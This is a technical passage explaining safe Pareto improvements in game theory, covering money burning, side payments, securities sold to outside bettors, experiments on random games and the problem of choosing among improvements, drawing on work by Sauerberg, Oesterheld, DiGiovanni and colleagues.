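Theorem 1 in the paper says which two-player games have an SPI by isomorphism when players can burn money. One of two conditions has to hold:

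- No surviving outcome is on the Pareto frontier of the original game.
- Exactly one surviving payoff vector is on the frontier, it gives some player that player's highest payoff in the reduced game, and this player has at least one other payoff there.

When the frontier vector gives one player their highest payoff and the other an intermediate one, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier theorem without burning also requires C to allow small gains for the first player alone. Burning removes this requirement and changes nothing else.

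In two-player games where plain token games offer no SPI, burning money can create one only in this case. The second player's payoffs cannot change here, so burning can benefit at most one of the players.

This makes the device less attractive. In the Hawk-Dove-Crazy game, player 2 gains nothing by signing and may later have to destroy 5 units of utility that nobody else wants destroyed. If player 2 expected to keep them, that token outcome would be worth (5, 5) instead of (5, 0), and the players could no longer rely on the isomorphism. So somebody has to enforce a loss that both players would rather cancel after the tokens have been chosen, as with the war that a draw may prescribe in the sea passage dispute.

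### Side payments

Suppose instead that the players can commit to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that utility moves between players without loss and that nobody runs out of it. The players can then divide any total as they like. A payoff vector is feasible if its total is neither lower than the lowest nor higher than the highest total in the original game. A safe plan never lowers a total, so only the upper limit matters:

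Σ yᵢ ≤ W,

where W is the highest total of any outcome. Burning adds nothing here, because the only new vectors would have totals below the lowest in the game.

With two players, the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line along which one player's gain equals the other's loss. An outcome on the old frontier can now be improved on if the players' payoffs sum to less than W.

This makes a large difference in the game with the action c, where both players get 3 if both choose c. The one-sided outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), used to be on the frontier, and they prevented any safe change with real payoffs. But their total is only 4, while W is 6. With payments, the players can add 1 to every default payoff:

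- (4, 0) becomes (5, 1). Both players choose c, and the second pays the first 2. The opposite outcome changes in the same way.
- (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), through a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes.
- (−5, −5) becomes (−4, −4). The players carry out the clash with probability 7/8 and choose c otherwise.

If the default is always one-sided, with each player equally likely to come out ahead, each player's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3. An order to play c would also give each player an average of 3, but not safely. Without payments, no safe plan could improve on this default, even with assigned utilities. Safe improvements therefore fall short of unsafe ones in this game because the players cannot compensate whoever would have won.

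Theorem 3, which holds for any number of players, gives the general condition. An SPI with payments exists if no surviving outcome has the total W. The players can then share the smallest shortfall equally, as in the example. If some surviving outcomes do reach W, an SPI exists exactly when some player meets three conditions:

1. The player gets the same payoff in all the surviving outcomes with total W.
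2. This payoff is the player's highest or lowest in the reduced game.
3. The player has at least one other payoff there.

The payoffs in outcomes with total W cannot change, because a gain for one player would be a loss for another. If the player's payoff in these outcomes is their highest, the players can compress this player's other payoffs towards it. If it is their lowest, they can stretch the other payoffs away from it. Everyone else's payoffs may stay the same.

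Asymmetric Chicken meets these conditions. It is symmetric except that player 1 gets 6 for daring unopposed, while player 2 gets 5. The highest total is therefore 7, at (6, 1), which is also player 1's best outcome. The SPI changes each of player 1's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves player 2's unchanged. The last column shows one way to produce the new payoffs.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do |
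|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | The same as before |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | Carry out (6, 1), and player 1 pays 4 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | Carry out (6, 1) with probability 0.6 and (3, 3) otherwise, and player 1 pays 1.2 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 | Crash with probability 0.88 and carry out (6, 1) otherwise, and player 2 pays 1.2 |

No other plan of this kind gives either player more in any outcome. The payoffs (6, 1) cannot change, and 1 lies between player 2's lowest and highest payoffs, so all of player 2's payoffs must stay the same. When only player 2 dares, the two payoffs add up to at most 7 and player 2 gets 5, so player 1 gets at most 2. A straight line that keeps player 1's payoff of 6 unchanged and raises 1 to at most 2 has a slope of at least 0.8, and a slope of exactly 0.8 makes player 1's other payoffs as high as possible.

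This result is unusual because Asymmetric Chicken has no dominated actions. In any two-player game without dominated actions, each player's favourite outcome is on the ordinary Pareto frontier. Unless the players share a favourite, the frontier therefore contains two different payoff vectors, and neither plain token games nor money burning can help. Side payments can help, because the players' combined payoff is rarely the same in both favourite outcomes.

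Side payments don't help in the Demand Game, however. The two annexation outcomes and mutual restraint all have the highest total, 2, but each country gets 0, 1 or 2 depending on which of them occurs. Neither country therefore meets the first condition, so war has to stay at (−3, −3). In the sea passage dispute, payments create more ways to divide the gains, but a clash of tokens still leaves each country with at most −4, because the argument for that limit used only the highest total, 7, which payments cannot raise.

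Players who agree on a default can do much more with payments. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) takes a particular Nash equilibrium as the benchmark and lets the players make a series of small commitments before the game starts. Under a technical condition on the equilibrium, they can reach any division of the highest total payoff that gives each of them more than the equilibrium does. The randomising equilibrium of Asymmetric Chicken gives player 1 about 2.54 and player 2 about 2.67, so an equal split of 7 would be better for both. But the split would not be safe, because player 1 would get 3.5 even if the default would have given them 6.

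Linear programs can find the safe plans for any number of players. With burning, the only change to the program for plain token games is that a correlated strategy must yield at least the token payoffs rather than exactly those payoffs. With payments, the program needs no correlated strategies and has two variables for each player, the slope and the constant of that player's map. Both programs can also maximise the smallest of several quantities, such as the smaller of two players' expected gains, which the earlier programs could not do.

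### Selling a security to an outsider

After a clash of tokens in Asymmetric Chicken, the players crash 88 per cent of the time. They could instead carry out (6, 1), whose total exceeds the required −15 by 22, if they had some way to get rid of the 22. They cannot keep it, because a clash would then no longer be bad enough to preserve the structure of the game. For the same reason, they cannot give it to a cause they value. But they can promise it to a stranger who pays for the promise in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this stranger an outside bettor. The scheme has four steps:

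1. The players create a security, a contract that pays its holder W minus the total of the default outcome that matches the tokens.
2. They sell it for a price x and share the proceeds equally.
3. They choose their tokens.
4. They carry out an outcome with the total W, pay the holder, and make payments among themselves so that each is left with the payoff from the matching default outcome.

Including the proceeds, a default payoff v becomes v + x/n, where n is the number of players. This is a positive affine map and makes everyone better off if x is positive.

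In the Demand Game with only the military actions, the countries can carry out mutual restraint, which has the highest total payoff, 2. War has a total of −6, so the security pays the difference, 8, after a clash. It pays nothing after the other token outcomes, whose totals are already 2. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each demands with probability 1/4 (Oesterheld and Conitzer), so a clash has probability 1/16. If the bettor expects this equilibrium, the security is worth 8/16 = 0.5, which gives each country 0.25.

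| Default outcome | Default payoffs | What the countries do | Payoffs including the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | −3, −3 | Refrain, and pay the holder 4 each | −2.75, −2.75 |
| Aliceland annexes | 2, 0 | Refrain, and Bobbesia pays Aliceland 1 | 2.25, 0.25 |
| Bobbesia annexes | 0, 2 | Refrain, and Aliceland pays Bobbesia 1 | 0.25, 2.25 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Refrain | 1.25, 1.25 |

The countries' expected total rises from 1.5 to 2, the maximum. The safe plans with assigned utilities reach the same expected total and also remove the harm from a clash, which here still leaves each country at −2.75. But this scheme doesn't require anyone to verify what a representative wants. It works like insurance in reverse, since the countries receive a fixed amount at the start and pay out when things go badly.

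Theorem 6 generalises the calculation. The players always carry out an outcome worth W in total, receive x from the bettor and pay out the security. If x equals the expected payout under some distribution over the token outcomes, the payment and the payout cancel on average, so the players' expected total under that distribution is W. Competition can produce this price, for instance if several bettors with the same beliefs bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

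The plan is safe at any positive price. If the bettor put the chance of a clash at 1/32, the price would be 0.25, and each country would gain 0.125 in every outcome. If the bettor put it at 1/8 while the true chance was 1/16, the countries' expected total would be 2.5, and the bettor would lose 0.5 on average. The bettor therefore needs probabilities to judge what the security is worth, and may regret buying it, but the countries can know that they gain without using any probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with leaving the forecasting to outsiders, who have no stake in the dispute and so no reason to misstate their forecasts to gain an advantage in it.

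Even a very unsure buyer should pay something for the security, since it never costs its holder anything after the purchase. By Theorem 5, SPIs therefore exist in almost every game. The theorem assumes a bettor who considers every surviving outcome possible and no others, and who pays a positive price whenever the security has a positive expected value. Under these assumptions, an SPI fails to exist only if all the surviving outcomes have the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher one.

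All this requires that selling the security doesn't change how the players choose their tokens. Three assumptions ensure this:

- Before the sale, the players make no commitments apart from those that set up the token game and the security. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely.
- The bettor's only contact with the players is the purchase. Somebody who receives 8 if two countries clash has a reason to provoke them.
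- The players learn nothing about each other from the price. A price of 2 would tell them that the bettor sees a 25 per cent chance of a clash, and this could change what they choose. They can avoid the problem by having a third party hold the money and keep the price secret until the tokens are on the table.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to guarantee in a real dispute. The bettor also has to trust the countries to pay 8 after a clash, sixteen times what they received. The model omits this risk because it assumes unlimited budgets.

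If no outsider is willing to assign probabilities, two groups with separate disputes can swap securities, so that each receives the other's payout. With two copies of the Demand Game, a pair of countries would receive 8 whenever the other pair's tokens clashed. The swap requires no forecast and cannot leave either pair worse off, but how much each gains depends on how the other pair's dispute goes.

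### How often the devices work in random games

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld used the same random two-player games as for plain token games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They left out outside bettors, since Theorem 5 nearly determines when selling them a security works. When payoffs are random, two outcomes almost never have the same total, so selling a security fails only if elimination leaves a single outcome and this outcome has the highest total in the game.

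For each of the other methods, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, assuming all surviving outcomes were equally likely. Games without an SPI count as zero in the mean gains below. In the last column, mixed dominance means that players also eliminate actions that a randomised strategy strictly dominates.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain | Games with an SPI under mixed dominance |
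|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement (simple SPI) | 7.5% | 0.0435 | 10.0% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 0.0504 | 13.8% |
| Token game with real payoffs | 9.0% | 0.0461 | 13.5% |
| The same, with money burning | 10.6% | 0.0492 | 16.4% |
| The same, with payments | 46.3% | 0.1508 | 51.6% |
| Assigned utilities, using the game's own actions | 6.4% | 0.0417 | 8.5% |
| The same, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 0.0478 | 9.5% |
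| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 0.0530 | 18.1% |

Copying actions lets the representatives treat two copies of the same action as different actions with different utilities. The comparison omits token games with assigned utilities, which give a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) whenever some surviving outcome lies below the Pareto frontier.

Payments help token games far more than the other methods, raising the share of games with an SPI from 9.0 to 46.3 per cent and more than tripling the mean gain. But in 33.0 per cent of all games, payments produce only SPIs that benefit one player and leave the other exactly as well off. Both players can gain in about 13 per cent of games, compared with 8 per cent for plain token games. Gains are also smaller in the games that have an SPI, averaging about 0.33 with payments and 0.51 without (the mean gain divided by the share of games with an SPI).

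Theorem 3 explains why so many of these SPIs are one-sided. If the outcome with the highest total payoff survives elimination, it cannot change, and a player can gain only if that outcome gives them their highest or lowest payoff. In a random game, this is much more likely to be true of one player than of both.

The results for money burning match the corollary. Allowing it increases the share of games where only one player can gain, from 1.0 to 2.6 per cent, and leaves the share where both can gain at 8.0 per cent.

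With every method, more games have an SPI when actions dominated only by a mixed strategy are also eliminated. Suppose one action pays 1 whatever the opponent does, and two others pay 3 and 0 in opposite cases. Neither of those two dominates the first action, but tossing a coin between them yields 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does, and so dominates it. Eliminating more actions leaves fewer outcomes that a plan has to preserve. In the paper's main text, the relative rise in the share of games with an SPI ranges from 11.3 per cent for token games with payments to 53.4 per cent for money burning, although the appendix gives 54.1 per cent for money burning.

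Eliminating more strategies does not help in every game. Suppose mixed dominance leaves only one outcome, and it is the best in the game for both players. Nothing can improve on it, so there is no SPI. But if ordinary dominance leaves other outcomes in the same game, an agreement to play the best one counts as an SPI.

People may not be able to carry out this much elimination, which matters when the players choose the tokens themselves. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, cite experiments in which people usually found the right action when it took one or two rounds of elimination, but did much worse when it took three or more. They also report evidence that people find it much harder to recognise actions that only a randomised strategy dominates.

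### What random payoffs leave out

Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one gave similar results, but the percentages depend heavily on the size and shape of the games.

In a 9 × 9 game with independent random payoffs, the chance that one given action strictly dominates another is 1/2⁹, or 1/512. Each player has 72 ordered pairs of actions, so the chance that either player has a dominated action is at most 144/512, or 28 per cent. For 20 × 20 games, this bound is below 0.1 per cent. So almost no large, random square game has outcomes that competent players would avoid but a safe plan could use. In such games, the methods without payments work only if both players have the same favourite outcome.

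Alon and colleagues show that if one player has 2 actions and the other has n, the second player keeps only about ln n + 0.58 actions on average after dominated actions are eliminated, or about five when n is 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested only games in which both players have the same number of actions, so their figures may understate how often dominance simplifies a dispute between a party with few options and one with many.

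A deeper problem is that real conflicts have structure that independently drawn payoffs lack. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues collected 122 sets of games that researchers had considered interesting or realistic, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, arms races and congestion games. A payoff table filled with uniformly random numbers has zero probability of belonging to any set they encountered. The performance of standard game-solving algorithms varied so much between kinds of games that results on random games could be a poor guide to the rest.

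One of Nudelman and colleagues' generators lets the user set the correlation between the players' payoffs. No method can produce an SPI at one extreme, where the players' interests are directly opposed, while an agreement on their shared favourite is safe at the other, where they want exactly the same thing. Independent payoffs lie between these extremes, and a given dispute may be much closer to one of them. They did not study SPIs, but their generators would be a natural way to test whether the ranking of the methods holds up.

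Random payoffs also exclude exact ties. Payments fail in the Demand Game because three of its outcomes tie for the highest total. If Aliceland's payoff from annexing the desert were 2.01 instead of 2, the tie would disappear and an SPI with payments would exist. But after a clash, this SPI would raise Aliceland's payoff by at most about 0.025, from −3 to −2.975, and Bobbesia would gain nothing. In the experiment, this game would still count as one where payments work.

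## Choosing among the safe improvements

A game with one SPI usually has many, and the players may want different ones. Suppose the countries in the Demand Game have only their military actions but can use tokens with assigned utilities. They can then replace war with any point on the frontier between (2, 0) and (0, 2). All these plans are safe, but Aliceland does best if war becomes (2, 0), and Bobbesia does best if it becomes (0, 2). Oesterheld and Conitzer call the choice among such plans the SPI selection problem.

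Their example adds an action to the original game. DL′ works like DL, except that if both countries choose it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. If that is worth (2, 0), a plan built on DL′ turns war into (2, 0), while the leaders' plan turns it into (1, 1). Compared with war, the new plan gains Aliceland 5 and Bobbesia 3, while the leaders' plan gains each country 4. Each country prefers its own favourite plan but would rather accept the other's than have no plan.

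A player may even be unable to rank the SPIs. If one mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the other three outcomes, the better choice depends on how likely war is, and the players may have no idea how likely it is.

### When both sides insist

Disagreement about the plan can leave both countries worse off than under the default. Under the conditional instruction described earlier, each country plays the new game if the other has submitted the identical instruction, and invades otherwise. If Aliceland submits the plan with DL′ and Bobbesia the plan with DL, the instructions differ, so both invade and war is certain. Under a milder instruction, the countries would return to the default when the demands differ, but they would still lose the improvement.

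Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem but argue that players can gain from SPIs without solving it. A player can submit a very compliant instruction, which accepts any SPI the others demand as long as that SPI cannot be safely improved further. In disputes like the Demand Game, every such SPI removes the war, which helps both sides. Even if Bobbesia demands (0, 2) in place of war, a compliant Aliceland gains 3 whenever war would have happened.

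The reply works less well in the game with action c. Suppose the default yields (1, 1) half the time and is otherwise one-sided. The safe plan that is best for the second player replaces (1, 1) with (1, 11/3). No safe plan improves on it, so a compliant first player accepts it and gains nothing.

Even if every player is compliant, somebody has to propose a plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem and suggest that players in a symmetric game may naturally settle on a symmetric SPI.

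### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask which safe improvements players would choose if they maximise their expected payoffs under probabilistic beliefs. As in program equilibrium, the players submit programs that read each other. In a subjective equilibrium, each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs about what the other player will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash.

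The earlier example of the two AI assistants, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game, ends in such a clash. The payoffs are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) for slots 1, 2 and 3, and (0, 0) for a clash.

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default, and adds a procedure for replacing bad results:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its own default.
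2. If so, it works out which outcome the two defaults would produce against each other.
3. It looks up a replacement for that outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the other program has the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise, each takes the action that its default would have taken.

If both owners replace every clash with slot 3, each gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by turning their program into a renegotiation program, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. This means that if the two programs do not renegotiate, the other program must respond as it would have to the default alone. Renegotiation then changes the outcome only if both programs agree on the change, which leaves neither player worse off.

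However, both programs must specify the same replacement. If one would replace the clash with (3, 1) and the other with (1, 3), both players still get 0, so they now have the same conflict over which replacement to choose.

### Offering several replacements at once

The players can make agreement more likely by having each program accept a set of replacements instead of just one. A fixed rule, called the selection function, then picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those both programs accept. If the sets don't overlap, the default result stands.

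Both programs have to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which one, because they can reach the same outcomes under any function by having each program accept only the outcome they want to reach. Players therefore have no reason to expect a better deal from one function than from another. They still need to agree on a function, but only in the way that they need to agree on a programming language.

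A program must also be able to adjust its set after reading the other program. Suppose the first player always accepts (1, 1) as well as some better outcomes. Against an opponent who would otherwise reject everything, this raises the first player's payoff from 0 to 1. But against an opponent with whom the first player would have reached (2, 0.8), the selection function may now pick (1, 1), since neither outcome is better for both. A program that can tell these opponents apart can accept (1, 1) only against the one who would otherwise reject everything.

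### The Pareto meet minimum

The theorem in the paper shows how far such offers can go without hurting the player who makes them. It uses the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the vector that gives each player the lowest payoff that player receives anywhere on the Pareto frontier:

PMMᵢ = min { yᵢ : **y** is on the Pareto frontier }.

If the players of the Scheduling Game can use lotteries, the frontier is the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff on it is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3.

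Let **x** be the outcome that the programs would otherwise reach, with or without renegotiation. The first player now adds to their set every feasible **y** with

y₁ ≥ max(x₁, PMM₁) and y₂ = max(x₂, PMM₂).

The outcomes the first player adds raise the second player's payoff to the PMM if it is lower than that at **x**, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The first player may gain any amount. The second player adds outcomes by the same rule with the roles reversed.

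After a clash in the Scheduling Game, **x** is (0, 0). The first player adds all outcomes that give the second player exactly 1 and the first at least 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The second player adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Even if the players had accepted only their favourite slots, their sets now have (1, 1) in common, so they meet in slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the following. Take any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the PMM. If all the players extend their programs in this way, the result is another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, in which everyone gets at least the PMM. For the first player, the argument goes through the possible responses of the other program:

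- If the other program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
- If it accepts some of them and the programs had not agreed before, they now agree on an added outcome, which is at least as good for both players as **x**.
- If it accepts some of them and the programs had already agreed on **x**, the selection function might pick something new. The theorem assumes that adding outcomes at least as good as **x** for everyone never leads the rule to pick something worse than **x** for anyone.

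Extending the program therefore never lowers the first player's payoff, whichever of these programs the other player has submitted. But it may not raise the payoff either, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if indifferent players choose the larger set.

The most important assumption is again that nobody punishes the offer. When the first player adds these outcomes, the other program may accept some of them too, but it must not withdraw anything it would have accepted before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the result, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, also assumes that the players commit independently of each other, that everyone knows all commitments are credible, and that everyone knows the payoffs.

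The assumption about punishment would be much less plausible if the first player offered more than the PMM. If the first player also accepted (2, 2), the second player could gain by refusing (3, 1) and holding out for (2, 2), which could reduce the first player's payoff from 3 to 2.

For the same reason, renegotiation does not guarantee the players any improvement on the PMM, even if they renegotiate for many rounds and gain something in each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for games in which at most one player can get their best feasible payoff at a time. Suppose each owner in the Scheduling Game expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. Each then offers the other only slightly more than 1, and they might finish at (1.01, 1.01), although (2, 2) was available.

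### How much the bound is worth

How much the PMM guarantees depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier runs from (0, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 0), the PMM is only (0, 0). Programs that guarantee the PMM would raise a clash worth (−5, −5) to (0, 0), but would not have to improve on (1, 1), even though both players prefer (3, 3).

In the Demand Game with only the military actions, the PMM is also (0, 0). The countries could produce it after a clash by fighting with probability 1/4 and refraining otherwise. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, war has probability 1/16, so replacing war with this lottery raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to about 0.94. Replacing war with mutual restraint would raise it to 1, but the countries would have to agree to that.

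Outcomes that nobody would choose can make the bound useless. In the full Demand Game, the frontier extends to (5, −5) and (−5, 5), where only one country is armed. The PMM is therefore (−5, −5), which is worse than war. In the game with the action c, the PMM is (−100, −100), although each player can guarantee themselves 0 by playing b. Players would have to exclude such outcomes for the bound to be useful.

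### Whether a fallback makes players bargain harder

A player who expects a clash to be harmless has less reason to avoid one, as in the earlier example of defaults that always demand the desert. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

The PMM can have the same effect. Suppose the second player in the Scheduling Game can accept slot 1, which is worth 1, or insist on slot 2, which succeeds with probability q. If failure pays 0, insisting is worth 3q, so the second player insists only if q is above 1/3. If failure instead leads to (1, 1), insisting is worth

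3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than 1 for every positive q. The second player now always insists. A first player who would have received 3 from an opponent who gave way gets 1 instead, and so loses by offering the fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's research agenda, acknowledges a version of this flaw in the paper's second, set-based algorithm. The extended program offers the PMM to any program that renegotiates in this way, however aggressive it is, so the other side has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The theorem still holds for players who are certain that the other side won't become more aggressive, but they have less reason to be certain than the paper suggests.

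The proposed remedy is for the first player to offer (1, 1) only to a program that does not bargain harder because of the offer. A program that drops (3, 1) from its set then also loses the fallback. This appears to solve the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

DiGiovanni's agenda describes two stricter conditions on how players set their demands. Participation independence requires a player to make the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demands as if the player had known in advance that the other would not take part. A player who demands 60 per cent of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of an SPI, meets the first condition but not the second.

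In the paper's setting, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and the default demands do not change when the other program renegotiates. Together with the assumptions about punishment, this makes each player willing to use an SPI. But it does not prevent harm from mistaken expectations. Suppose q is 1/5 and the second player insists on slot 2 because they expect a fallback. If the first player does not offer one, insisting is worth 0.6 to the second player, whereas accepting slot 1 would have been worth 1. The first player is worse off too. Foreknowledge independence would rule this out, but researchers disagree about whether players need it.

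Another reply is that delegation answers the objection, but only if the parliaments delegate early enough. Suppose they first assign utilities that make a clash of tokens as bad as war, and then leave all the demands to Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob still want to avoid a clash. But if the parliaments set the demands themselves, knowing that war has been ruled out, they have a reason to demand more. A parliament that expects a safe plan might also appoint a more stubborn commission. Oesterheld has raised a similar concern about decisions that people make in the years before they hand their affairs to an AI system with substitute goals.

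Another risk is that players who refuse to use SPIs may treat any use of one as weakness and bargain harder against everyone who uses them, without examining how each user's program would respond. Conditional offers do not deter these players, because they don't want the fallback anyway.

In the forum discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one commenter doubts that clever agents need SPIs to avoid disagreements about fairness, and expects agents that follow logical decision theories to solve the problem without special attention to bargaining. Such an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used. DiGiovanni's agenda holds instead that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on what is fair. If the commenter is right, SPIs will seldom be needed, but having one ready would do little harm as long as it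 did not change anyone's demands.

### How often players want different improvements

Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random two-player games to measure how often the selection problem arises. They measured an SPI's value to each player as that player's expected gain over the default, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. They counted a game as a conflict if both players could gain from SPIs but had different favourites.

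For these conflicts, they calculated the average share of a player's largest possible gain that the player keeps by accepting the other's favourite SPI. They also calculated this share for the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains.

| Method | Same favourite (% of games) | Real conflict (% of games) | Share kept at the other's favourite | Share kept at the Nash solution |
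|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement (simple SPI) | 4.85 | 2.66 | 14% | 67% |
| The same, with payments | 4.74 | 5.37 | 10% | 55% |
| Token game with real payoffs | 4.88 | 3.17 | 15% | 68% |
| The same, with money burning | 4.87 | 3.17 | 14% | 68% |
| The same, with payments | 4.94 | 8.35 | 9% | 62% |
| Assigned utilities, using the game's own actions | 6.19 | 0.22 | 46% | 82% |
| The same, with copies of actions | 6.76 | 0.68 | 75% | 92% |
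| The same, with payments | 4.67 | 7.43 | 7% | 54% |

Payments make agreement harder because they let the players shift gains between them. In token games with real payoffs, nearly all the games where both players can gain only with payments are real conflicts.

The players rarely disagree about which plan is best when plans assign utilities and use only the game's own actions, without payments or copies of actions. They have different favourites in 3 per cent of the games where such an SPI exists, compared with 39 per cent of the games where both can gain from a plain token game. One likely reason is that these plans have to move whole rows and columns, which leaves few alternatives.

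The figures also show how much players can lose by following the compliant instruction that Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend. In a plain token game with a real conflict, players who accept the other's favourite lose about 85 per cent of what they could have gained, while with a compromise they would lose about a third. The loss varies a great deal between games. When the countries in the Demand Game use tokens with assigned utilities, a method that the experiment leaves out, a compliant country keeps 3 of a possible 5, or 60 per cent. In the game with the action c, under the forecast used above, a compliant player keeps nothing.

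Sauerberg and Oesterheld found similar results with three other standard bargaining solutions. All these calculations assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. But that value depends on private forecasts, which players may misreport.
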